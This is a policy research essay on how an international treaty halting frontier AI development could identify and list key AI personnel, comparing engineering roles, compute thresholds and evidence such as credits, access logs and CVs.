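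DeepSeek is the more troubling example for anyone hoping to control know-how by listing people. In effect, it repeated what the Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes did, but much faster. A list drawn up in 2023 from the staff of the leading companies would have missed most of its team.

Scher expects that if frontier groups stopped publishing and leaking, outsiders would know only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind. That would be a short delay compared with the four or five years the Soviet Union and Britain spent on a bomb they already had a description of. Secrecy is also hard to maintain because many algorithmic secrets are small enough to explain in a conversation.

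A late start can be an advantage. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the step in less time than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suspect that this step depended less on tacit knowledge. They also point out that the later countries, unlike the Americans, already knew it could be done. Anyone who reproduces an existing AI model also knows it can be done, and can skip approaches that the first developer spent money ruling out. A project to build superintelligence would not have this advantage, because nobody has built a superintelligence to copy.

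A treaty like the MIRI draft would slow the spread of knowledge, though guides already online would remain. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. After some years at that level, few people would have recent experience with a large training run. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats this kind of loss of expertise as one reason nuclear disarmament would be hard to reverse.

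During a halt, AI skills would probably erode less completely than bomb-making skills, because working code would survive and many people would keep running permitted models. But some of the skill needed for the largest training runs would be lost, and the veterans of those runs would become more valuable to a secret project as their number fell. A list might therefore be more useful five years into a halt than on its first day.

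### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that people do the work, but AI now does some of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users.

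The high score for monitoring is a problem for the tacit knowledge argument. Judging the health of a training run from noisy signals seemed like a good example of a skill that takes years to learn, but agents now do much of that work. They do worse at a kind of programming whose rules engineers can mostly write down. Tacit skills may therefore not be the last to be automated, although checking a run for a few hours is easier than deciding whether to stop one that has cost tens of millions of dollars.

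AI agents still need more supervision on longer tasks. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

Similar evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, overall progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from automation, not just from more chips. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it might be about to meet this threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has investigated the company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met the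 threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the investigation.

Scher may be right that a violator will eventually need only computing power, but a list would start losing its value well before then. If AI agents let a company move twice as fast with the same staff, a secret project working at the old pace could presumably manage with fewer people. As the number of experts it needs falls from hundreds towards ten, recruiting all of them from outside the list becomes easier, even though the project still needs every one of them.

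Automation also moves some of the know-how from people into AI models. A state that copied the weights (the adjustable numbers) of a capable research model before a treaty took effect could run as many copies as its chips allowed, and its declaration of personnel would not reveal this. Running a model takes relatively few chips, and Scher doubts that any company's security would hold against a well-resourced state.

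Scher suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research. For example, a treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and cap its score on tests of AI research ability. It is late to prevent such models, since OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, but a treaty could still stop them from improving and restrict who may run them. Monitoring AI systems would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

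The usefulness of a list of experts therefore depends heavily on when the agreement takes effect. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. International agreements are slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. An AI treaty signed in 2027 on that schedule would take effect in 2031, when its list of experts might already be obsolete. An emergency halt in 2027, by contrast, would leave violators with agents that still need a good deal of human help, and the people who can give that help would stay important for as long as the halt held.

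People could remain necessary longest for choosing which research questions to pursue, dividing a limited supply of chips between them, and deciding whether a large run should start, continue or stop. OpenAI's percentages provide little evidence about this work because they count already defined tasks that take a few hours, while it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

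It is also uncertain how much of this work depends on rare skill. People may go on allocating chips mainly because a company or government wants a person to be responsible for the budget, and a state can give that authority to anyone it trusts. Choosing research directions is more likely to require know-how that a secret project could not easily replace. A researcher who can reliably tell which of twenty promising ideas will still work at a thousand times the scale would save such a project a great deal of computing power, which would be its scarcest resource after automation. Few people have had the chance to learn this, since it takes access to very large training runs, but AI systems can also practise this kind of prediction.

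## Which engineering roles hold that know-how?

Training a frontier model takes several kinds of engineer, and some would be much harder for a secret project to do without than others. A list based on know-how can leave out jobs that a good programmer could learn in a few weeks, but it should include the people whose absence would delay a project by months or waste a large part of its computing time.

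### How developers divide the work

The most detailed public breakdown is probably still the one in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. It has separate headings for pretraining, long context, vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation, and deployment. Many of the people under pretraining have a specific job listed beside their name. For example, one led throughput, another led uptime and stability, and two were in charge of hardware and software correctness.

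OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) no longer gives individual jobs, but its headings still show roughly where the people were.

| Heading in the GPT-4.5 credits | Names | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundational contributors | 22 | 6% |
| Research | 76 | 21% |
| Scaling | 87 | 24% |
| Safety systems | 33 | 9% |
| Deployment | 127 | 35% |
| Executive leadership | 19 | 5% |

The largest group worked on deployment, turning a finished model into a product. A secret project has no customers, so it could do without nearly all of this group. The scaling group, whose job was to make training work on a very large cluster, is bigger than the research group. A treaty drafter would probably care most about the 22 foundational contributors, but that heading doesn't describe their work. They include OpenAI's chief system architect, so they are not all researchers.

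DeepSeek's lists are less informative. The DeepSeek-V4 list (Xu and colleagues) puts 270 people (85%) under research and engineering and 48 (15%) under business and compliance. An earlier list, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), at least had a separate heading for data annotation. The newest, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), again has a single heading for engineers, but it marks two people as departed who were still on the team in the V4 list.

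How much engineers specialise depends a lot on team size. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), on a family of models from the chip company Nvidia, lists 68 names under pretraining data alone. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Nakamura, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), on a Japanese model, lists one person in all ten technical categories, and that person is the only name under post-training methodology. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Lübbering, Rutmann and colleagues, 2026) credits the same four people with the architecture, cluster tuning, scaling, training run and emergency debugging. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, 2026), from a slightly larger Russian team, lists eight people under architecture, eight under evaluation and three under the infrastructure for running the finished model.

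A small illegal project would therefore look for a few generalists, and sorting people by role would not help inspectors much. Roles matter more for a project that has tens of thousands of chips and aims to surpass the best existing models, so comparisons between roles should assume a project of that kind.

### Pretraining research

Pretraining researchers choose the model's architecture and the method for adjusting its numerical parameters. They also use small training runs to predict how a large one will turn out. Without these researchers, a project might spend months training a design that stops improving early, or the run might diverge, meaning the model's errors grow instead of shrinking.

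Nvidia's engineers describe two divergences in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The model took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain by the usual rule of thumb, more than six times the limit in the MIRI draft. The run first diverged after about 8 trillion tokens because the engineers had tried to save time by switching some sums from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. These sums combine the corrections to the model from chips working on different data. The less precise numbers rounded away the contribution of two add-on modules, which help the model predict several tokens ahead and each counted for only a twentieth as much as the main model. The engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, restored the 32-bit sums and carried on.

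After about 16 trillion tokens the run diverged again, and nobody found out why. Switching the whole model to more precise numbers didn't help. Looking back, the engineers found some warning signs, such as signals in the early layers that had been growing since about 7.5 trillion tokens. They got past the problem by returning to the 15-trillion checkpoint, lowering the learning rate early and ending the run at 20 trillion tokens, sooner than planned.

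Similarly, Xu and colleagues at DeepSeek describe two techniques that keep training stable, but say that the principles behind them "remain insufficiently understood". Another team can copy these techniques without understanding them, but may not know what to do if they fail on a larger model.

Part of the skill is knowing when to leave a training run alone. Lockwood quotes a team member from OpenAI's discussion of GPT-4.5, who estimates that when the run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. Stopping it each time would have wasted a lot of computation.

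Documentation is good for models somewhat behind the frontier. Nvidia published one such model, along with its training recipe and much of its data. A researcher who had trained smaller models could probably repeat that work within a few months. The leading companies publish much less about their largest runs, and a newcomer would find it hard to learn from small experiments how such a run goes wrong. Preparing for GPT-4.5's main training run took about a year, so a year is a reasonable guess for how long a capable outsider would need. That could be too high if AI agents take over more of the experiments.

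### Training infrastructure

Infrastructure engineers divide a model among thousands of chips, keep the network between them fast, and restart the run when something breaks. In most large runs, every chip has to finish its part of a step before any can start the next. One broken chip therefore stops all the others, and bigger clusters have more frequent failures.

*TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure of one failure every 7.9 hours, on average, for a job on 1,024 chips. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of that run, or one every 2.8 hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions. The team still kept training running more than 90% of the time.

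That approach works poorly on much larger clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report a failure every 18 minutes at Meta's newer scale. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes, which left only 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) for training. They divided the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, with a full copy of the model in each group. If a chip fails, its group drops out and the others continue. The group then copies the current model from its neighbours and rejoins. This shortened the stall to about 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%.

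At 100,000 chips, a team that knew only the older method would lose more than half of its computing power. That loss would be especially harmful to a secret project, because every extra chip makes the project easier to detect. But a project with only 10,000 chips could get by with methods that are already well understood. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job at the Chinese company that ran on 9,600 chips, did useful work up to 97% of the time, and handled faults largely automatically.

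Automation handles obvious hardware failures well, but people still have to deal with failures that leave no clear trace. One example is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In a job on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers. Finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, the only evidence was a sudden jump in 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters.

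It can also be hard to tell a hardware fault from a programming mistake. Wan and colleagues looked at 62 crashes in large jobs in which a program had tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. The engineers' own code caused 41 of them, and faulty infrastructure caused the other 21. Engineers also keep changing the code during a run. About 17% of the incidents on ByteDance's platform were deliberate restarts, mostly so that engineers could install improvements or try new settings.

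OpenAI's team had both kinds of trouble with GPT-4.5. Moving to a larger cluster brought more infrastructure failures, and more kinds of them, according to Deciphr AI's notes. The team had built tools to tell hardware faults from corruption and from errors in its own code, but the faulty PyTorch sum still took a long time to find. It crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps, so it would have been easy to ignore, and it was in code that most users never reach. In Lockwood's excerpts, the team says that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what its older system could have kept running, and that the next tenfold increase would need better fault tolerance.

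New hardware causes problems even for small clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 60 servers with a new generation of Nvidia chips. Expanding from 16 servers to 60 cut the measured training speed by 22% until the developers reorganised the work. Loading the data took over eight hours because processes were waiting for access to the same files.

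Infrastructure skill is scarce, but it is better documented than one might expect. Meta and ByteDance have published their methods in detail, and in OpenAI Podcast's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network*, two OpenAI engineers discuss a network design that the company is making public. Academic teams have also learned the basics. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports training on 480 chips, with hardware trouble almost every week and four spare servers kept to deal with it. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes having to resubmit jobs by hand after each failure.

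Engineers from a cloud company or a supercomputing centre could probably take over a run on 10,000 chips within a few months. Replacing the people who have kept 100,000 chips working together would be much harder, perhaps taking a year or more, because few organisations own a cluster that large to learn on. AI agents might shorten this time, as they already monitor runs well, but finding a bug that an expert team considers the least likely cause of a problem is harder than monitoring.

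### Data

Data engineers collect text and code, filter out the bad material, decide how much of each kind to include, and increasingly have other AI models write new examples. Poor data usually produces a weaker model rather than crashing the training run, so developers might not notice the problem until they have used most of their computation.

Training data can have a large effect on a model's performance. Nvidia's engineers took a partly trained model and added synthetic questions and answers, based on the practice sections of public tests, to its training data. Its score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. Some of that gain may reflect familiarity with the style of the questions, but a separate legal dataset also raised a smaller model's average on legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team said data had become a tighter limit than computation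 in some respects.

A data engineer is nevertheless fairly easy to replace. The work is well documented, and a project can download whole datasets that Nvidia and others have already cleaned. The skills also seem to carry over between stages of training. In *K2-Horizon*, 8 of the 11 people under pretraining data also worked on post-training data. A competent programmer could be useful within weeks, though deciding on the final mix for a very large run takes more experience, and it makes sense to treat the person who does that as a pretraining researcher. (Outside labelling firms raise a separate question about contractors.)

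### Post-training and reinforcement learning

Post-training staff design tasks for the model to practise, write programs that check its answers, and run the reinforcement learning. They have to anticipate what the model will learn from an example. When Nvidia's engineers gathered other models' solutions to software problems, they filtered out attempts that kept switching between editing and testing without making progress, or that used forbidden version-control commands. Even if such an attempt solved the problem, it would teach the model bad habits.

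Reinforcement learning is also awkward to run, because one system has to train the model while others generate its attempts and check them. At Nvidia, these systems had different versions of the same low-level software installed, and some crashed at startup without explanation. Starting a job on more than 1,000 chips took about 49 minutes. Servers spent most of that time separately compiling the same code, and saving the results for reuse cut this step from 38.8 minutes to 0.4.

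GPT-4.5 is good evidence that pretraining skill is no longer enough. It was OpenAI's largest model, but it had no special training in step-by-step reasoning. In OpenAI's own comparison, it scored 36.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason, scored 87.3%. On a test of fixing real software bugs, GPT-4.5 scored 38% and o3-mini 61%. Pretraining still mattered, since GPT-4.5 did better than o3-mini on a multilingual test of general knowledge and on a set of freelance programming jobs.

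Mostly different people did OpenAI's pretraining and reasoning work. The credits for o1, its first reasoning model, list 21 foundational contributors. None of them is among the 22 foundational contributors to GPT-4.5, and only three appear anywhere in the GPT-4.5 credits. Departures from the company or OpenAI's choices about whom to credit may explain some of the difference. Still, a list of the people who pretrained GPT-4.5, the company's largest model, would have missed most of those who developed its reasoning models.

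The overlap is greater among senior staff. Three of the seven people OpenAI credits with leading the o1 research are also listed as executives in the GPT-4.5 credits. Altman wrote that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor led GPT-4's pretraining and built much of the infrastructure behind OpenAI's discoveries. He also credited them and two colleagues with driving the first ideas that led to its reasoning models. A secret project would gain more from hiring one person with that breadth of experience than several specialists.

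Reinforcement learning has clearly made post-training skill more important, but that skill did not stay scarce for long. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI first released o1. Nvidia first tried large-scale reinforcement learning with *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and published the software for others to use. About six months later, it had redesigned its process for Nemotron 3 Ultra, training more than ten specialist models and combining their abilities in one model. Nvidia already had excellent engineers and plenty of chips, so another group might need longer than six months.

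Pretraining experts are therefore still worth listing, and so are reinforcement learning experts. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, describes the transformer, large-scale pretraining and reasoning as the three things that general AI needs, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. A violator might not need both groups, though. Nvidia has published the base model of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the version before post-training. A secret project could download it, skip pretraining and use all its chips for reinforcement learning. It would then hardly need pretraining researchers until it wanted a better base model.

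### Evaluation and serving

Evaluators find out whether the model is actually improving, which is difficult because a model that has seen the test during training will seem more capable than it is. OpenAI's team tested GPT-4.5 on the company's internal code, which was unpublished, so the model could not have memorised it. Evaluations also reveal some hardware problems, and Meta's engineers detected some cases of silent corruption this way.

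A project without evaluators would waste effort on changes that don't work, but it could easily find new evaluators. Hundreds of tests are public, along with the software to run them. An experienced machine learning researcher could put together a reasonable set within a few weeks, although it takes more skill to devise a test for an ability that no existing model has. Evaluators may be more useful as witnesses, because they know how capable a model is before anyone outside the company does.

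Serving engineers make a finished model answer requests quickly and cheaply. A secret project would have few users and could run the model on free software such as vLLM. But reinforcement learning also depends on serving software, because the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts. Some of Nvidia's start-up failures occurred in vLLM as Nvidia's engineers spread it over many servers. A project that relied on AI agents for research would also need to serve those agents. A few good serving engineers would be valuable to a secret project, but a great many companies employ people with this experience, and the project could probably train a replacement in a few months. AI agents are not yet much help with this work, since they fail at most of its complex coding tasks.

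### Chip designers and safety researchers

Chip designers know a great deal that is relevant to AI, but a secret training project wouldn't need them because it would use existing chips. A new design usually takes years and then needs one of the very few advanced factories. If a treaty also restricts chip research, inspectors could monitor chip companies instead, as the notes to the MIRI draft suggest, or keep a separate list. Adding thousands of chip designers to a list of AI personnel would make it harder to notice when someone important had gone missing.

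People who write low-level programs for existing chips belong with the infrastructure engineers, even if they work for a chip company. Their programs determine how quickly the hardware can do each calculation, and OpenAI relied mostly on specially written ones for GPT-4.5.

Safety researchers are harder to classify. Some write policies or test how a model could be misused, and would be little help in training one. Others train models themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4 report put reinforcement learning and alignment under one heading, and the company says it trained GPT-4.5 with new supervision methods alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A researcher who can train a model to refuse dangerous requests knows much of what it takes to train it to write better code.

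Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development so that researchers have time to learn how to control a superintelligence. A treaty that discouraged people from working on safety would defeat that purpose, so there is a case for exempting safety staff. But a company could exploit a blanket exemption by moving its reinforcement learning team into the safety department. It would be better to list anyone who has run large-scale training, whatever the aim, and exempt other safety staff. Those who test unreleased models could still go on a list of witnesses.

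### Why job titles are a poor guide

A list of job titles would not capture these distinctions at many AI companies, because most of the technical staff have the same title. In March 2023, Fortune (2023) described Pachocki as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. The GPT-4 report, published the same week, credited Pachocki as the overall lead for pretraining. A conference page from the AI Accelerator Institute gives Andre Saraiva's title as "Member of Technical Staff" and also describes Saraiva as a key contributor to OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

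If inspectors asked such a company for every Member of Technical Staff, the list might include the people who build its phone app. If they asked for its senior pretraining scientists, the company might truthfully reply that nobody has that title. A company that wanted to hide someone could also quickly change that person's title.

Asking what each person could do during a covered run would be more useful. The declaration might include everyone who had permission to start a job on more than, say, 1,000 chips, who approved changes to the training code, or who was on call when the run failed. Most of this information is in the same cluster and code records that inspectors would use to check a project-based declaration. Those records would miss a senior researcher who gives advice but never touches the system, so inspectors would also need to ask who decided on the design and who could order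 a run to stop.

### Ranking the roles

The table ranks the roles by their priority for listing, assuming a secret project that is trying to pass the existing frontier. The top three are close. Infrastructure comes first because its hardest problems appear only on clusters that very few people have used, but a project with 10,000 chips or fewer would have more trouble replacing its researchers than its infrastructure engineers. Post-training would move to the top for a project that started from a downloaded model.

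| Role | Necessity | Replaceability | Documentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training infrastructure | High. With the older restart method, 100,000 chips would train only 44% of the time (Salpekar and colleagues). | Low at 100,000 chips, where few people have experience. Moderate at 10,000, where automation handles most faults (Wan and colleagues). | Good. Meta and ByteDance have published their methods, but rare bugs still take experts days to trace. |
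| Pretraining research | High for a new base model. A change in number format was enough to derail Nvidia's run. | Low. Nvidia's team had to rescue its run from a second divergence that it could not explain. | Moderate. Open recipes exist, but leading companies publish little and DeepSeek cannot fully explain its own fixes. |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | High. The smaller o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 in mathematics by 87.3% to 36.7%. | Moderate. Nvidia went from its first large-scale attempt to a much more complex process in about six months. | Good. Nvidia has published its software, practice tasks and recipe. |
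| Data | Moderate. Better data raised a science score from 30.8 to 41.9, but a project can download much of what it needs. | High. Many people do this work, and most of the pretraining data team in *K2-Horizon* also worked on post-training. | Very good. Developers have published entire datasets. |
| Evaluation | Moderate. Evaluators catch false progress and some silent hardware errors. | High. An experienced researcher could set up standard tests within weeks. | Very good. Most tests and the software to run them are public. |
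| Serving | Low for a project without customers, moderate if it depends on reinforcement learning or AI agents. | Fairly high. Many companies employ such engineers, though AI agents still do badly at the complex coding. | Good. Free software such as vLLM does most of the job, with some trouble on large clusters. |

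## How could experience be measured, and where could a threshold be set?

Two people with the same job title can differ greatly in how useful they would be to a secret project. One infrastructure engineer may have kept 100,000 chips working together for three months, while another looks after forty servers at a hospital. A treaty could distinguish between them with an experience threshold, a test of past work that decides who goes on the list. The obvious test is whether a person has led a frontier-scale training run.

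Inspectors couldn't apply that phrase as it stands, because it doesn't specify how large the run must be, what leading it involves, how many runs a person must have led, or how recent they must be. A drafter also has to say which records would settle a dispute.

### How large is frontier-scale?

Laws usually define a frontier model by the computation used to train it. The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty could adapt one of these model thresholds to cover people by listing anyone who has led a training run above it.

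A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute would probably exclude the people who led GPT-4.5, even though it was OpenAI's largest model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that it used about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵ would exclude the team behind DeepSeek's R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ according to Scher and colleagues, and the Nvidia engineers who dealt with two divergences while training Nemotron 3 Ultra. A threshold of 10²⁴ would include both teams, but it would also include the university group that trained K2-Horizon.

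Any fixed computation threshold also covers more people each year, because training runs keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 such models, plus 22 more that it thought were below that level but couldn't rule out.

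*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models different thresholds would cover. The table gives its median forecasts for the end of each year.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total so far | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

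If each run had ten leads and nobody led more than one, a 10²⁵ threshold would cover 450 people at the end of 2025 and 1,650 at the end of 2028. The real numbers would be lower, since the same people often lead one model after another, but they would still rise. The forecasts are also very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306 models for 10²⁵ at the end of 2028.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has a similar projection for 10²⁶: one model in February 2025, around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch database, which includes only publicly known models, so their similarity is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

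Regulators may be slow to raise a fixed threshold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) proposed regular reviews of the EU's training-compute threshold. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the European Commission had not committed to an update. A treaty body that needed American and Chinese agreement for every change might be even slower.

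### A fraction of the largest run

The last row of the table stays flat because it compares each run with the largest one so far. A treaty could use the same comparison and list people who had led a run at least a tenth as large as the largest at the time.

However, one company can then move the cut-off for everyone. At the start of 2025, the largest model with an estimate on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵, which would have put the cut-off at 5 × 10²⁴. In February xAI released Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶, which would have raised the cut-off ninefold. The size of a training run is also not a reliable sign of skill. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A cut-off tied to the tenth-largest run would be steadier.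 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses a similar rule, calling a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by computation at its release.

A tenth may also be too strict. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the cut-off would have been 5 × 10²⁴, and R1 would have just missed it. A cut-off of about a thirtieth would have included R1 without making the list much longer. Kumar and Manning's medians for that range are 20 to 24 models a year, compared with 14 to 16 for a tenth.

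If a treaty bans large training runs, a relative threshold would have to freeze at its last level before the ban. Otherwise, if the largest legal run were 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold of a tenth of the largest current run would fall to 10²³ FLOP, and the treaty would start listing people who lead small, permitted projects. A fixed threshold stops covering more people once a ban takes effect, since nobody can legally lead another run above it. The growing number of people it covers is mainly a problem for treaties that monitor large runs without stopping them.

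### Checking the size of a run

Inspectors with access to the developer's records could settle most arguments about the size of a training run. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, ten thousand chips would do 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and reach a total of 10²⁵ in 29 days. Inspectors can compare the total from the cluster records with the usual estimate based on the model's size and training data. If the records show three times as much computation as the model seems to have needed, inspectors should ask what the rest was used for.

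Outsiders' estimates are much less exact. Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence, and a "likely" one should be accurate within a factor of ten. If a likely estimate is 10²⁵, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 10²⁴, where the MIRI draft sets its ban, to 10²⁶, the threshold in SB 53.

Post-training needs its own rule. SB 53 adds the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the computation used for the original training. This makes sense for classifying models, but as a measure of personal experience it would give far too much credit to a student who downloads a huge open model and fine-tunes it over a weekend. If a treaty counted only the computation in the stage a person led, it would miss many reinforcement learning experts, because their runs have usually been smaller than pretraining runs. A reasonable compromise would be to count only the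 post-training computation for this work and set a lower threshold for it.

### What counts as leading a run

Job titles and credits are too unreliable to determine who led a training run. A treaty would do better to define a leader as someone who had the authority to change or stop the main run, or a large part of it.

Someone at Nvidia had to decide how to rescue the Nemotron 3 Ultra run when it diverged for the second time. A person who can make that decision has the kind of experience a secret project would want, whatever their title. The treaty should set a minimum period, perhaps 30 days, so that an engineer who covers for the lead over one weekend doesn't qualify.

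Working on one training run should be enough for someone to be listed. GPT-4.5 took about two years from planning to release, so a rule that required two runs would leave out people with very recent and relevant experience. Cancelled and failed runs should count as well. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had used 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP while it was still in training, and engineers on such a run learn a great deal even if the company never releases the model.

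If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, the largest run from three years ago is less than 1% as large as today's (5 × 5 × 5 = 125). The person who led it may never have dealt with the faults that appear on a modern cluster. This supports counting only experience from about the last three years before the treaty takes effect, as long as growth continues at that rate until then.

### Evidence about individuals

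Authorship is easy to check but is weak evidence of who did what. A model report may list 300 authors in alphabetical order. Contributor credits are more useful when they state each person's job. Companies have a reason to give credit generously because they use it to reward staff, but they would quickly become less generous if credits led to inspections. Credits from before the negotiations are therefore better evidence than later ones.

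Authority over computation is better evidence of experience, because a company risks money on it. Few employers would give someone they didn't trust control of $50 million of chip time just to mislead an inspector. But the formal authority may belong to a director who approves whatever the pretraining team requests and couldn't diagnose a failing run. Asking who can change a run, as well as who can approve spending on it, would help identify such cases.

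Access logs record what people did, but not how well they did it. A junior engineer who restarts failed jobs at night may appear in the logs more often than anyone else. When an AI agent does the work, a log might show only the agent's account, and OpenAI's agents already succeed at most of the run-monitoring tasks they receive. The treaty could require a named person to be responsible for each agent's account, but a company might name somebody unimportant.

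Pay could help inspectors choose whom to ask about, but it would be a poor reason to list anyone. High pay suggests that an employer would struggle to replace someone. It can also mean that the person joined early and received shares, or that two companies were bidding for them. A state laboratory may pay its best engineer only a civil service salary.

Peer nomination can reveal what no document records, such as who found a bug after everyone else had given up. But people mostly nominate colleagues they know, and may leave out friends who don't want to be on the list. A company could also agree with its staff to name only people it wouldn't mind losing. Inspectors would learn more by asking people at several companies separately, and should then check the names against the logs.

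### What CVs can and can't show

A government might prefer simply to search CVs. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues tested that approach on a large scale in *How much technical talent is there?*, published in March 2026, while studying whether IT consultancies could supply researchers for AI safety work. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that seemed to offer machine-learning services, which together had about 3.27 million employees. They then combined keyword searches of LinkedIn profiles with the judgements of three language models.

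Their median estimate was 1,121 highly technical researchers, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. At 126 of the 403 firms, they detected nobody who met their definition. With an interval this wide, a state making a treaty declaration could report either 300 people or 3,000 and stay within it. The interval also covers only the uncertainty about the total. A list has to name people, and it could name the wrong ones even if its total were reasonable.

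Schons and colleagues tested their method on 585 CVs that two people had already classified. It recognised 79% of the experts and correctly rejected 92.6% of the others. But experts are extremely rare in consultancies. If a government used the method on all 3.27 million employees, and 1,121 of them were experts, the same rates would lead it to flag about 890 experts and 242,000 other people, so only about one flagged person in 270 would belong on the list.

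The study avoided that result by starting from assumptions about how common experts are, from 10% of staff at the smallest firms to 0.1% at the largest. Those assumptions can outweigh the evidence. For Anthropic, which has 2,000 employees, the median estimate was 9 researchers. The method assumes that 1% of staff qualify at a firm of that size, which is 20 people. It then halves estimates based on keyword counts alone, as Anthropic's was, because the language models had not assessed its CVs. The starting assumption and the halving therefore give about 10 by themselves. Schons and colleagues call the estimate of 9 implausibly low and recommend different assumptions for AI companies.

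The same error rates would matter much less inside an AI company. If half of its 2,000 employees qualified, the method would correctly flag 790 people and wrongly flag 74, so 91% of those flagged would belong on the list. It would still miss 210 people who qualify. So although CVs are a very bad way to search a whole industry, they could be a useful first check on a known developer's declaration.

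For a treaty, the definition also selects the wrong people. To qualify, someone had to be able to build and train a model like GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. The language models' instructions also excluded people who optimise hardware for machine learning without designing models, which could leave out many of the infrastructure engineers a secret project would need most. One keyword filter dropped any CV that contained "leader", "chief" or "management". These choices were sensible for finding hands-on researchers, but a drafter who reused them could exclude the people who had led large training runs.

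Schons and colleagues also tested some firms directly. They approached 97, received 20 applications and gave eight firms a three-day work trial. The task was to add a method for making a model forget information to an existing codebase. They recommended three firms, which scored above 90%, and conditionally recommended two more. AI agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30–40%, but those models date from the summer of 2025 and newer ones would probably do better. The firms charged from $45 to $350 an hour, and two worked for free, which is another reason to be careful about using pay to measure skill.

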